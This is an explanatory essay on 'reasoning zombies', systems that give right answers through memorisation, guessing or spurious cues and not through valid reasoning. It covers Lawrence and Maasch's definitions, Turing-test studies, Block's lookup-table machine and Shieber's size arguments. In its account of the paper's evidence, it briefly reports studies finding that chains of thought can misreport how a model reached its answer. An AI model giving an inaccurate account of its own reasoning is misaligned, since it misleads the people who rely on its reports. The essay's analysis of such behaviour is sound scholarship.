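# Reasoning zombies: how to tell systems that reason from systems that only appear to

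## What a reasoning zombie is

A reasoning zombie is a system that behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that valid reasoning needs. Suppose a multiple-choice test asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 6 rolls each and selling 5 rolls. The options are 35, 37, 42 and 47, and a system correctly picks 37. It may have worked out the answer by multiplying 7 by 6 to get 42, then subtracting 5. It may have recalled the answer because the same question and answer were in its training data. It may have guessed, with a one in four chance of being right. Or it may have relied on an irrelevant cue, such as the test writer's tendency to put the right option second.

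All four machines print 37, but only the first works it out from the trays, the rolls and the sale. If the baker fills 8 trays instead, the machine with the stored answer may well still print 37 when it should print 43. Asking to see the working is of limited help, because training text contains worked solutions as well as answers, and a machine can reproduce "7 × 6 = 42, 42 − 5 = 37" from memory as easily as "37". There are other routes to an answer too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from both memorisation and comprehension, meaning grasping an answer at once without a multi-step procedure, and links this division to Descartes's distinction between intuition and deduction. Answering without reasoning is not necessarily a fault, since most adults know 7 × 6 without working it out.

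Most of the machines at issue today are language models, which are neural networks (very large sets of adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. To produce text, the model predicts a piece, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers found in 2022 that these models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just asked for step-by-step thinking. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write this text without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024.

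In that further training, according to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), developers first teach the model to imitate the format of a reasoning process. They then reward it for chains of thought that a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores highly. In mathematics and programming they can also use a verifier, a separate program or person that checks an answer or proof without relying on how it was found. All of these rewards depend on the text the model writes and not directly on what happens inside the network as it writes, so a model could in principle earn them by reasoning or by some other means. Quanta reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders do not see even the full text.

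### The definition and the three claims

The term "reasoning zombie" comes from Rachel Lawrence of Microsoft Research and Jacqueline Maasch of Cornell Tech, who use it in *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025) for any system that superficially behaves as an autonomous reasoner but has no valid reasoning mechanisms inside. A step is valid if it comes from applying a stated rule exactly, and a process has process validity if every step is valid. A system can sound like a reasoner without reasoning validly, because what it says may come from memorisation, guessing, or what Lawrence and Maasch call Clever Hans effects, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

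Lawrence and Maasch distinguish perfect reasoning zombies from imperfect ones. A perfect zombie would behave exactly as a true reasoner does in all circumstances, so no question could reveal the difference. They regard this kind as purely theoretical. An imperfect zombie behaves like a reasoner much of the time but sometimes fails to, like the machine that still has 37 rolls after the eighth tray.

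They claim that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist and that it is possible in theory, and often in practice, to tell them from reasoners. They also say that people who deploy AI have to work out which uses need a reasoner.

*Beyond Reasoning Zombies* is a position paper that argues for a view and contains no experiment of its own. Its accompanying code is a set of deliberately trivial Python programs that show a computer can run the definition. For evidence, Lawrence and Maasch rely on other people's studies, which found that chains of thought can misreport how a model reached its answer, that accuracy collapses as puzzles get more complex, and that models perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Several of those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are now outdated. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that one of the best-known results, from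 researchers at Apple in 2025, came from a training quirk in obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the general caution is fair, and researchers on the other side of the argument accept that failures of older or smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones.

The first claim, that imperfect zombies exist, is also in slight tension with Lawrence and Maasch's decision not to rule on whether current reasoning models are reasoners, or on what kind of reasoning they can do and how much. The two positions are compatible if the first claim means only that at least one system gets right answers to one sort of question by the wrong means. Anyone who has trained a classifier on a flawed dataset has probably built such a system. Judging reasoning models as a class would require far more evidence.

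The second claim looks stronger in theory than in practice. The poster for a workshop version of Lawrence and Maasch's *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies* lists as open questions whether a neural network's parameters can store rules, how one would locate them, and where to find the mechanisms that would ensure they are applied exactly. If nobody can yet answer these questions for a large model, the "often" in the claim is as much a hope about method as a finding. In the meantime, researchers can identify particular zombies on particular tasks.

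### Process and product

The definition rests on the difference between a process, such as reasoning, and its product, such as an answer. A system can reach correct answers without reasoning, so accurate answers alone don't show that it reasoned. Lawrence and Maasch credit this worry to François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, who warned in 2019 against confusing the process of intelligence with the artefacts it produces. They also cite Herbert Simon, who held that a theory of limited rationality must consider the quality of both a decision process and its outcome. *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), the slides for a later version of the paper, adds Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing software can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Similarly, a test can expose a reasoning zombie, but passing it doesn't prove that a system reasons.

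The argument shows that a score can't prove a system reasons, though a score can still help rule out other explanations. A machine guessing among four options has about one chance in a million of getting ten questions right in a row, so ten right answers effectively rule out guessing. If the questions are really new, the answers also rule out simple recall. Each explanation other than reasoning makes its own predictions, so an examiner can rule them out one at a time, but the list of alternatives has no obvious end.

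Quanta reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one attempt. Bubeck says the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University does not dispute the achievement, but his working hypothesis is that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, they stitch together reasoning-shaped text, learned from a vast number of examples, into a result that someone can then verify. The model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist, but approximate retrieval is harder to rule out. A correct proof does not show whether its author reasons, because its conclusion follows from its premises no matter what wrote it.

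*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* argues that a model that imitates the written form of step-by-step thought, and solves problems by doing so, is reasoning. If that is right, a system that imitates reasoning well enough is not a zombie. Lawrence and Maasch would answer that a system can imitate the form without applying the rules exactly, and that such a system will sooner or later produce a step that does not follow. This disagreement is about what "reasoning" should require, which examining the outputs will not settle.

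A system can follow a valid process and still give answers that are nearly always wrong. Lawrence and Maasch give the example of a program that responds to every question with "4". It applies its one rule exactly every time, so it meets their standard of validity, though they admit it does so vacuously. It is not sound for arithmetic, because soundness requires true premises as well as a valid process. The example also shows that calling a system a zombie makes sense only relative to a stated set of rules. A machine that looks up stored answers may be right nearly every time and may apply the rule "print what is in the table" without error, but it is a zombie with respect to arithmetic because it is not applying the rules of arithmetic.

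### The philosophical zombie, and where the analogy breaks

Lawrence and Maasch took the word "zombie" from the philosophy of mind and call the likeness rough, though it is rougher than their wording suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) defines philosophical zombies as exactly like us in all physical respects but without conscious experiences. A philosophical zombie that stepped on a nail would flinch and cry out but feel nothing.

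Robert Kirk brought the word "zombie" into the debate in 1974, and David Chalmers made the idea famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). The idea is used to argue against physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. If physicalism is true, the physical facts about a person determine everything about that person, including experience. But we seem able to conceive of a physical duplicate with no experience. Chalmers argues that if such a duplicate is conceivable, it is possible, and that if it is possible, the physical facts do not determine experience and physicalism is false. He does not think that zombies could exist under our laws of nature, and his argument does not require it. Critics have disputed every step. Kirk himself came to doubt that zombies are conceivable, and in *Zapping the Zombies* he grants that the idea seems to make sense and then asks whether it does.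 When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 24 per cent thought zombies possible, 37 per cent thought them conceivable but impossible, and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable.

None of that bears on reasoning zombies, because an examiner could detect one. A philosophical zombie shares every physical fact with a conscious person, so by definition no examination could expose it. A reasoning zombie differs from a reasoner in mechanism, which is a physical fact. If one program returns 42 for 7 times 6 by multiplying and another by looking in a table, anyone who reads the code can tell which is which. Even if a reasoning zombie answered every question perfectly, inspecting its mechanism could expose it. A physical duplicate of a reasoner would have the same mechanisms and so would be a reasoner, which means that a reasoning zombie in Kirk's original sense is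 a contradiction.

Lawrence and Maasch blur this distinction slightly by describing philosophical zombies as systems that superficially *behave* like conscious beings. This weaker notion requires the same behaviour but not the same physical make-up, and their own zombie resembles it more closely. Their zombie could be exposed in principle, but a large neural network can't be read the way a ten-line program can, so the practical gap between the two zombies may be narrower than the logical one.

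Reasoning is also distinct from consciousness. Lawrence and Maasch say they do not argue that reasoning implies understanding or consciousness. Lean, a computer language in which software checks mathematical proofs step by step, applies its rules exactly, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. A person who ticks the second box out of boredom is conscious but is not reasoning.

In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe uses a similar phrase for a different idea. She holds that reasoning in the ordinary sense requires self-awareness, so whatever an AI system does is "zombie reasoning", even if it shares some of a human reasoner's processes as well as the outputs. Lean's proofs are therefore zombie reasoning by her standard, though they are model cases of reasoning by Lawrence and Maasch's. A reader objects in a comment under Lowe's essay that nobody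 can publicly check private experience, so her criterion would leave us unable to say that other people reason. Lowe may still be right about the moral weight of the word, since we blame people for what they do on reflection. But her criterion gives an examiner nothing to test, and "reasoning zombie" below always has Lawrence and Maasch's meaning.

The comparison of chatbots with zombies is older than either usage. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot called Z. Its code, training data and parameters are open to inspection, it excels on every existing or future language test, and it seems to have no subjective experience. They argue that people who say Z understands are using a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert, and that people who say Z doesn't understand must be adding consciousness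 as a condition, since nothing else separates Z from a person.

A third answer, which leads to reasoning zombies, is that whether Z understands depends on how it works and not on whether it is conscious. If Z merely exploits accidental correlations or looks up replies in a huge table, it does not understand. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z could not work in either way, because it would eventually fail a test, and by definition Z never does. An accidental correlation breaks down somewhere, and Z would fail there. A table in finite hardware holds finitely many entries, while human language allows infinitely many meaningful texts, so Z would eventually meet a text that is not in the table.

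The reply works for Z, because Z is perfect by definition. It is much weaker for real machines, since nobody can give infinitely many tests. A real system can pass every test it has been given and still have a missing entry that no test has reached. Such a system is an imperfect reasoning zombie. Lawrence and Maasch focus on the question of mechanism, which Goldstein and Stanovsky could set aside.

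### From "zombie" to "superficial emulation"

The term dates from early 2026. The preprint has a 2025 copyright line, but its reference list includes web pages consulted in late January 2026. An earlier draft by Lawrence and Maasch already has the name, the perfect and imperfect kinds and the three claims, but it mentions only memorisation and guessing as common ways to appear to reason. The revision added Clever Hans. Lawrence and Maasch then presented the work under the same title at a workshop on logical reasoning in language models at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference held in Rio de Janeiro. Their workshop poster gives the reasoning zombie a numbered definition, next to those of validity and soundness.

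Lawrence and Maasch (2026) dropped the word "zombie" from the title when they renamed the paper *Position: Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* for ICML, another large machine-learning conference, held in Seoul in July 2026. The abstract doesn't mention zombies, but neither did the preprint's. The conference poster, *What is AI reasoning?*, is more telling because it repeats the earlier definitions of reasoning, validity and soundness almost word for word but leaves out the definition of the zombie. Under the heading "reasoning versus superficial emulation", the slides list the same causes as before, namely memorisation, guessing and Clever Hans effects.

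The preprint already used the substitute phrase, "superficial emulation", in the paragraph that introduced the reasoning zombie. The change therefore seems to be one of presentation, and the standard that a reasoning zombie fails to meet is the same as before. "Superficial emulation" has the advantage of not bringing up consciousness. But it names a kind of behaviour, whereas "reasoning zombie" names the system that produces it, and people usually have to decide whether to trust the system.

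## Whether conversation alone can settle the question

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, whereas one can discuss precisely whether a computer does well in a particular game. In the first version of his game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Diane Proudfoot notes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

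*Who are you?* (2026) traces the 70 per cent figure that often accompanies Turing's test to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000: an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The figure is not the test's pass mark. Turing also accepted that a thinking machine might fail because it thought too differently from a person to imitate one well. He claimed only that passing is enough, and if it were enough to show reasoning, no reasoning zombie could pass.

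### Recent Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the three-player game with language models at UC San Diego, in a study they released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Each judge spent five minutes chatting on a split screen with a person and a machine, then had to pick the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and the rest recruited through an online platform. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would win about half its games. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) reports that judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human in 73 per cent of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, from 2024, in 56 per cent. GPT-4o, also from 2024, won 21 per cent, and a 1960s program called ELIZA won 23 per cent.

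The two successful models had instructions to play a specific human character with a specific writing style. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and LLaMa 38 per cent. Telling a model to play a character gives it no new way of drawing conclusions, yet it doubled GPT-4.5's score. Bergen thinks the models won because they made mistakes as a person would, and Jones also mentions tone, directness and humour. The undergraduates were slightly better judges than the online group, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus. None of these cues has to do with whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and some count against a good reasoner. For example, a judge could identify a machine by how quickly it multiplies two eight-digit numbers, so a wrong answer would help it pass as human.

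ELIZA's score is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a version of the program only two hundred lines long. It looks for key words, ranked by importance, and prints a stock reply to the highest-ranking one it finds. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark containing "my" or prints a line that fits almost anything. Judges took ELIZA for the human about as often as they did GPT-4o, even though, of the two, only GPT-4o can work out anything about the baker's rolls.

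GPT-4.5 is an old model by now, but newer tests have not restored the judges' advantage in text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, whose organisers expected the model to struggle with the language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. These results show no sign of an advantage for the judges, though 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate one. Judges did have an advantage in speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. Many of the systems came from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. In any case, neither an artificial voice nor a convincing typing error is evidence of whether a system reasons.

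Some critics want a harder version of the same test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that Jones and Bergen's judges got worse at spotting the machine over time, when judges in a well-run test should get better. It cites ten experiments with longer conversations, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4, a system from 2023, nine times. Jones and Bergen ran a separate fifteen-minute version, and UC San Diego reports that models can pass at that length too. Longer conversations with more suspicious judges would be a better test of imitation, but Block argues that no conversation could be enough, however long it is or however good the judge.

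### The lookup-table machine

The mathematicians Claude Shannon and John McCarthy gave an early form of the argument in *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited in 1956. They noted that someone could in principle build a machine that stored a reply to every input it might receive. If the replies were well chosen, the machine would meet Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit our usual idea of thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), credits them with the first sketch of the idea, which Block worked out in full. Block uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the possession of thought or reason, rather than cleverness, so his argument bears directly on reasoning.

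He starts by making the behavioural view as strong as he can. Human judges may be gullible, as ELIZA showed, or prejudiced against machines, so he removes the judge and supposes that everyone agrees on what counts as a sensible reply. He also considers what a machine has the capacity to do, whatever anyone types, rather than only what it happens to do in one test.

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.
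2. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations an hour long. A large team with enough time could list every one in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A very simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.
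4. The machine has a sensible reply to anything that anyone could type within the hour. By the definition in step 1, it is intelligent.
5. But all the machine does is search a list, and Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies is that of the people who wrote them.
6. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

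A lookup-table machine is an imagined machine that converses by finding each reply in a stored list of all sensible hour-long conversations. If someone gives it a word problem about how many rolls a baker has left after filling the eighth tray, it prints 43 because a programmer worked out the answer in advance. It is a zombie with respect to arithmetic, since it gives correct answers without calculating them, and no question asked within the hour will reveal this.

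Block concludes only that at least one kind of internal processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. He does not think that intelligent beings must work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but who turn out to process information in a very different way, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. The table lacks what he calls "richness" of processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but his argument doesn't require him to. Anyone can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive, even without a better definition.

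One objection is that every computer's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and that what it did with them would be its own work. By contrast, when the lookup-table machine prints a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Language models don't fit neatly into either case. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but nobody wrote their replies in advance, and people disagree about how much they have learned general methods and how much they reassemble other people's solutions.

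Another objection is that the table can converse only for a limited time. Goldstein and Stanovsky relied on this to argue that any finite table would eventually fail some test. Block answers that people have a time limit too, since few could pass a Turing test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. His opponents could reply that a person would carry on indefinitely with unlimited memory and no need to die, but that is a claim about the mechanisms inside the person, which they were supposed to leave out of their account.

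### The reply from size

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the table. A conversation of 2,000 characters, or roughly 400 words, written with 30 different symbols could be any of 30²⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10²⁹⁵⁴. Most of them are gibberish. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so a reader who has seen the text so far is on average about as unsure of the next character as of a coin toss. On that estimate, about 2²⁰⁰⁰ plausible conversations remain, or 10⁶⁰², while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller table could store a single reply to each thing the interrogator might type, but if the interrogator types half of the characters, it would still need about 10³⁰¹ entries.

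Block knew this, and put the number of strings for an hour's conversation at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. He added that physics might even permit the machine, since the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber argues that current physics rules this out. A region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides, and the limit for the universe is about 10¹²⁰ bits.

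To be safe, Shieber allows the machine 10²⁰⁰ bits. At one bit per character, the number of possible texts doubles with every character, so even this store runs out at about 670 characters, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If his estimate of the storage were too low by a further thousand orders of magnitude, the length would rise only to about 800 words. For an actual language model, the limit can be calculated from the number of parameters instead of from cosmology. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and at 16 bits each they hold about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. A complete table would fill that space after about 43 characters, or nine words, so LLaMa is not using a table like Aunt Bertha's to hold a five-minute chat.

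Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the point in 2009 with a simpler task. He imagined a person who can't add but has a book of instructions for finding the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. The input has 200 digits, so there are 10²⁰⁰ possible inputs, and no book could list them all. But a short book could give instructions for adding each column from right to left and carrying. It might include a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, but the table would be one part of a procedure that works for any list of numbers. Levesque concludes that someone who gets the right answers from a book of feasible size is adding.

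But an examiner can set only a few of the 10²⁰⁰ sums, and a machine could easily store a few answers. Shieber deals with this gap by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which one party questions another until the chance of a false result is tiny. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one she started from. If the structures differ and he has enough computing power, he can tell. If they are the same, the drawing matches both and he can only guess. If they repeat this for twenty rounds, a guesser has about one chance in a million of being right every time.

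Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. In this argument, a machine has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If an examiner draws *k* sequences at random, the probability that a machine without the capacity would respond sensibly to at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine could store replies to a thousand sequences if its designer knew which ones would be drawn. Without that knowledge, it would need replies to a large share of all possible sequences, which are too many to store. Shieber offers this as an analogy, not a formal proof, and real judges' remarks are far from random. Judges tend to open with small talk, which makes up a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and is the easiest part to prepare for.

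### What a machine of limited size might be doing

The size argument shows convincingly that a machine of feasible size can't be looking up every answer if it does well on questions drawn at random from a huge range. It must compress, meaning it must cover many more cases than it could store one by one. A valid procedure compresses very well, but a collection of heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) also compresses. For example, a machine might estimate a sum from the leading digits, get the last digit exactly from the last column, and recall the most common sums. It would need little storage and would often be right or nearly right.

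In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, John Loeber gave the model large numbers to add. It got about 70 per cent of the sums right, and in several of the wrong answers the thousands digit was one too low. He suspected that the model had several internal ways of handling a sum, at least one of which only approximated addition. These were informal trials of a 2023 model, so they don't show what the reasoning models of 2026 can do. They show that a system can be much too small to store a table of all the answers and still fail to add exactly.

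Levesque's conclusion is stronger than Shieber's because Levesque requires the right answer for every input, and a compact book that met this requirement would compute addition somehow. But no examiner can check every input. If a machine answers a thousand random sums correctly, the examiner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it gets fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such sums wrong. A machine that mishandles a rare pattern of carries could easily pass. Shieber's threshold for conversation is even looser, since a machine can meet it and respond senselessly to nearly half of all possible sequences, whereas process validity requires every step to be exact. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, not to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

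Block also saw the gap. Ordinary people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine could match them by combining a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. He adds that anyone who includes a size limit in the definition of intelligence is no longer defining it by behaviour alone, because size is a fact about the inside of the machine. Shieber accepts this but answers that behaviour, together with a very weak assumption about physics, can show that a machine meets the limit. Block is right about the definition, but Shieber's answer is more useful to someone who has to test a machine.

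*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* would count some heuristics as reasoning because people also use shortcuts to work through problems whose principles they don't fully understand. But it accepts that reasoning without understanding remains brittle and prone to common-sense errors, and a tester can look for this brittleness.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument against the Turing test, but it concerns understanding rather than reasoning. Searle imagines that he sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would find fluent. Since he would understand none of it, Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.

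The argument assumes that the man in the room applies the rules correctly. If they are rules of inference and he applies each one exactly, the process is valid by Lawrence and Maasch's standard, whether or not anyone understands the conclusions. Levesque's adding room, designed as an answer to Searle, illustrates the difference between applying rules correctly and understanding the result, since a person who works through the columns correctly is adding even if they don't know that the marks stand for numbers. Shieber finds Searle's premise, that no mere manipulator of symbols could be intelligent, "too woolly to argue against". Block doesn't accept the premise either, and holds that some symbol manipulators are intelligent.

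### When behaviour can support a verdict

To draw conclusions from behaviour, a tester therefore has to know something about the machine as well as its answers, including how much it can store. Without a limit on storage, the lookup-table machine could account for any performance. The limit has to cover everything the machine can reach during the test. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears to be a genius by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests in the same way, by relaying each judge's messages to the other. A model that can consult the web or a person during a test might also be relaying someone else's reasoning.

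The tester also has to know what the machine was trained on. No language model could store every conversation, but it could answer the tester's questions from memory, without reasoning, if they were in its training data. If the model was trained on much of the public web, it takes some work to find questions that weren't.

The questions also have to be unpredictable. Shieber's statistics depend on the examiner choosing questions at random and keeping them secret. If the examiner stays on topics the developers prepared for, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", which is worthless as evidence. Its transcript looks exactly like that of a successful test, so a published conversation is much weaker evidence for its readers than for the person who chose the questions.

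A test of addition can meet all of these conditions. An examiner can generate twenty ten-digit numbers by rolling dice, give them to a machine of known size with no outside connection, and check the answer with a calculator. Legal argument and medical diagnosis are much harder to test this way, because nobody knows how to draw a case at random from all possible cases, and experts may disagree about the right answer. In those fields, a run of good answers is evidence about cases like the ones in the test, and the examiner has to judge how far it extends to others.

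## Choosing a definition of reasoning to test against

A test of reasoning is harder to design than a test of addition because everyone agrees on what counts as adding, but not on what counts as reasoning. If a model solves 90 per cent of a set of puzzles, we can't conclude that it reasons unless solving them requires reasoning, and nobody can check that without first defining reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

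Lawrence and Maasch complain that AI researchers often test for reasoning without first choosing a definition of it. Many benchmarks consist of "reasoning tasks", meaning tasks that would require an average person to reason when seeing them for the first time. But a machine may be able to do such a task without reasoning. For example, most people would have to work out which day of the week 3 March 2031 falls on, while a phone can look it up in a stored calendar.

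Dictionaries don't help much, since Merriam-Webster defines reasoning as the use of reason. It also doesn't help to define reasoning by what current models do, such as writing chains of thought, spending longer on a question or searching through possible solutions. In one survey of AI researchers, 44.7 per cent agreed that reasoning involves a search process. Lawrence and Maasch reply that a program can work through fixed instructions without searching. They quote Herbert Simon's example of a program that proves theorems by adding one line after another. We can describe this as search when we ask how the program finds the proof, or as reasoning when we ask whether each line follows from earlier ones.

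To test whether a system reasons, researchers can use an operational definition, which specifies what to observe. Psychologists, for example, can define anxiety as a score on a questionnaire. Other people may prefer a different definition, but everyone knows what was measured.

### Beliefs, evidence and rules

On Lawrence and Maasch's definition, to reason is to apply rules repeatedly to beliefs and evidence. At each step *t*, the reasoner is in a state with three parts. The evidence, Eₜ, is the information it has received from outside so far. The beliefs, Bₜ, are mostly conclusions it has already drawn. The rules, Rₜ, are functions, so each gives a definite output for a given input. Local rules update the beliefs and meta rules update the rules. A step takes in any new evidence and then applies one rule of each kind:

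Bₜ = local rule (Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = meta rule (Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

In a system that learns by trial and error, a local rule might revise the estimated reward for an action, and a meta rule might change how quickly the system revises such estimates.

A reasoner also needs a way to choose which rules to apply. Lawrence and Maasch call this a selector and treat it as part of the reasoner, not of the reasoning. A selector can be hand-written, learned from data or even random. It can choose rules creatively, but the rules must then be applied rigorously. For example, a neural network could suggest which rule to try next, and ordinary code could apply it.

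A step has process validity if it comes from applying one of the current rules to the current state. The system must apply the rule exactly, in Lawrence and Maasch's words "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are all true by some outside standard.

### A short deduction

Suppose a program has to work out whether a race is cancelled. Its evidence consists of three premises: it rained last night; if it rained last night, the streets are wet; and if the streets are wet, the race is cancelled. It has two local rules. *Modus ponens* derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", using the first conditional on the list that yields something new so that the rule is a function. *Joining* links the first two premises with "and". The only meta rule leaves the rules unchanged, and a stopping rule ends the process when the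 program reaches a conclusion about the race.

| Step | Local rule applied | Evidence | Beliefs afterwards | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The three premises | None | *Modus ponens*, joining, leave the rules alone |
| 1 | *Modus ponens* | The same | The streets are wet | The same |
| 2 | *Modus ponens* | The same | The streets are wet; the race is off | The same |

On each pass, the algorithm reads any new evidence, selects and applies a local rule and then a meta rule, and adds a line to its record. After step 2, it stops and returns its beliefs and the record.

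If the selector had picked joining at step 1, the program would have formed the valid but useless belief "it rained last night, and if it rained last night, the streets are wet". Always picking joining would produce only valid steps but never lead to a conclusion about the race. If the organisers hold the race in any weather, the third premise is false, and the program's second step is valid but not sound.

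Logicians use "valid" more strictly. They call it a fallacy to infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet", because a street-cleaning lorry might have wet the streets. A program that applied this bad rule exactly would still have process validity, since Lawrence and Maasch accept any rule that takes and returns the right types of thing. It would fail on soundness, which requires true rules as well as true beliefs. Process validity therefore doesn't guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises in the ordinary sense unless the rules are also good.

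Good rules can deal with uncertainty and still be applied exactly. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of rain last night, and that the streets are wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights and 20 per cent of dry ones. If the streets are wet, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that it rained at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 per cent.

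A machine can also learn uncertain rules from examples. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) asks how people can tell whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine when nobody has taught them about Greek philosophers' kitchens. Presumably they chain together rules they learned separately. The paper describes a method called Robust Logic, in which each learned rule updates a picture of the situation. The chain is sound if the rules hold for the situations that arise along the way. This condition is hard to meet because each update may produce a situation unlike those the machine learned from.

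### Exact application of the wrong rules

Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge that their definition covers some unimpressive systems. One is the program that answers "4" to everything. Another is a next-word predictor that counts how often each word follows another in its training text and prints the most frequent successor. Suppose "is" occurs 1,000 times in that text, followed most often by "the" (90 times) and only twice by "forty-two". Given "seven times six is", the predictor uses only the last word and prints "the". It has applied its rules exactly, so the step is valid. They accept this, and say the important question is whether the rules suit the intended use.

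The lookup-table machine counts as a valid reasoner too. Its beliefs are the conversation so far, its evidence is the latest remark, and its rule is to find a matching entry and print the reply. Any fixed program qualifies, because Lawrence and Maasch let the rules be the instructions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text through a long series of multiplications and additions, then picks one. Apart from rounding, the hardware does this arithmetic exactly, even when the model writes that 7 × 6 = 44. So the model, though a valid reasoner with respect to next-word prediction, may still be a zombie with respect to arithmetic.

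A network could apply the rules of addition by predicting words, just as a pocket calculator adds by switching currents on and off. Finding out whether a given network does so requires examining that network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can't do arithmetic because it only predicts words. The inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later training for other purposes.

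A system is a zombie only relative to a stated set of rules, so testers have to name the rules before they see any results. Otherwise, somebody can always describe a rule that the machine applied exactly, whatever it did.

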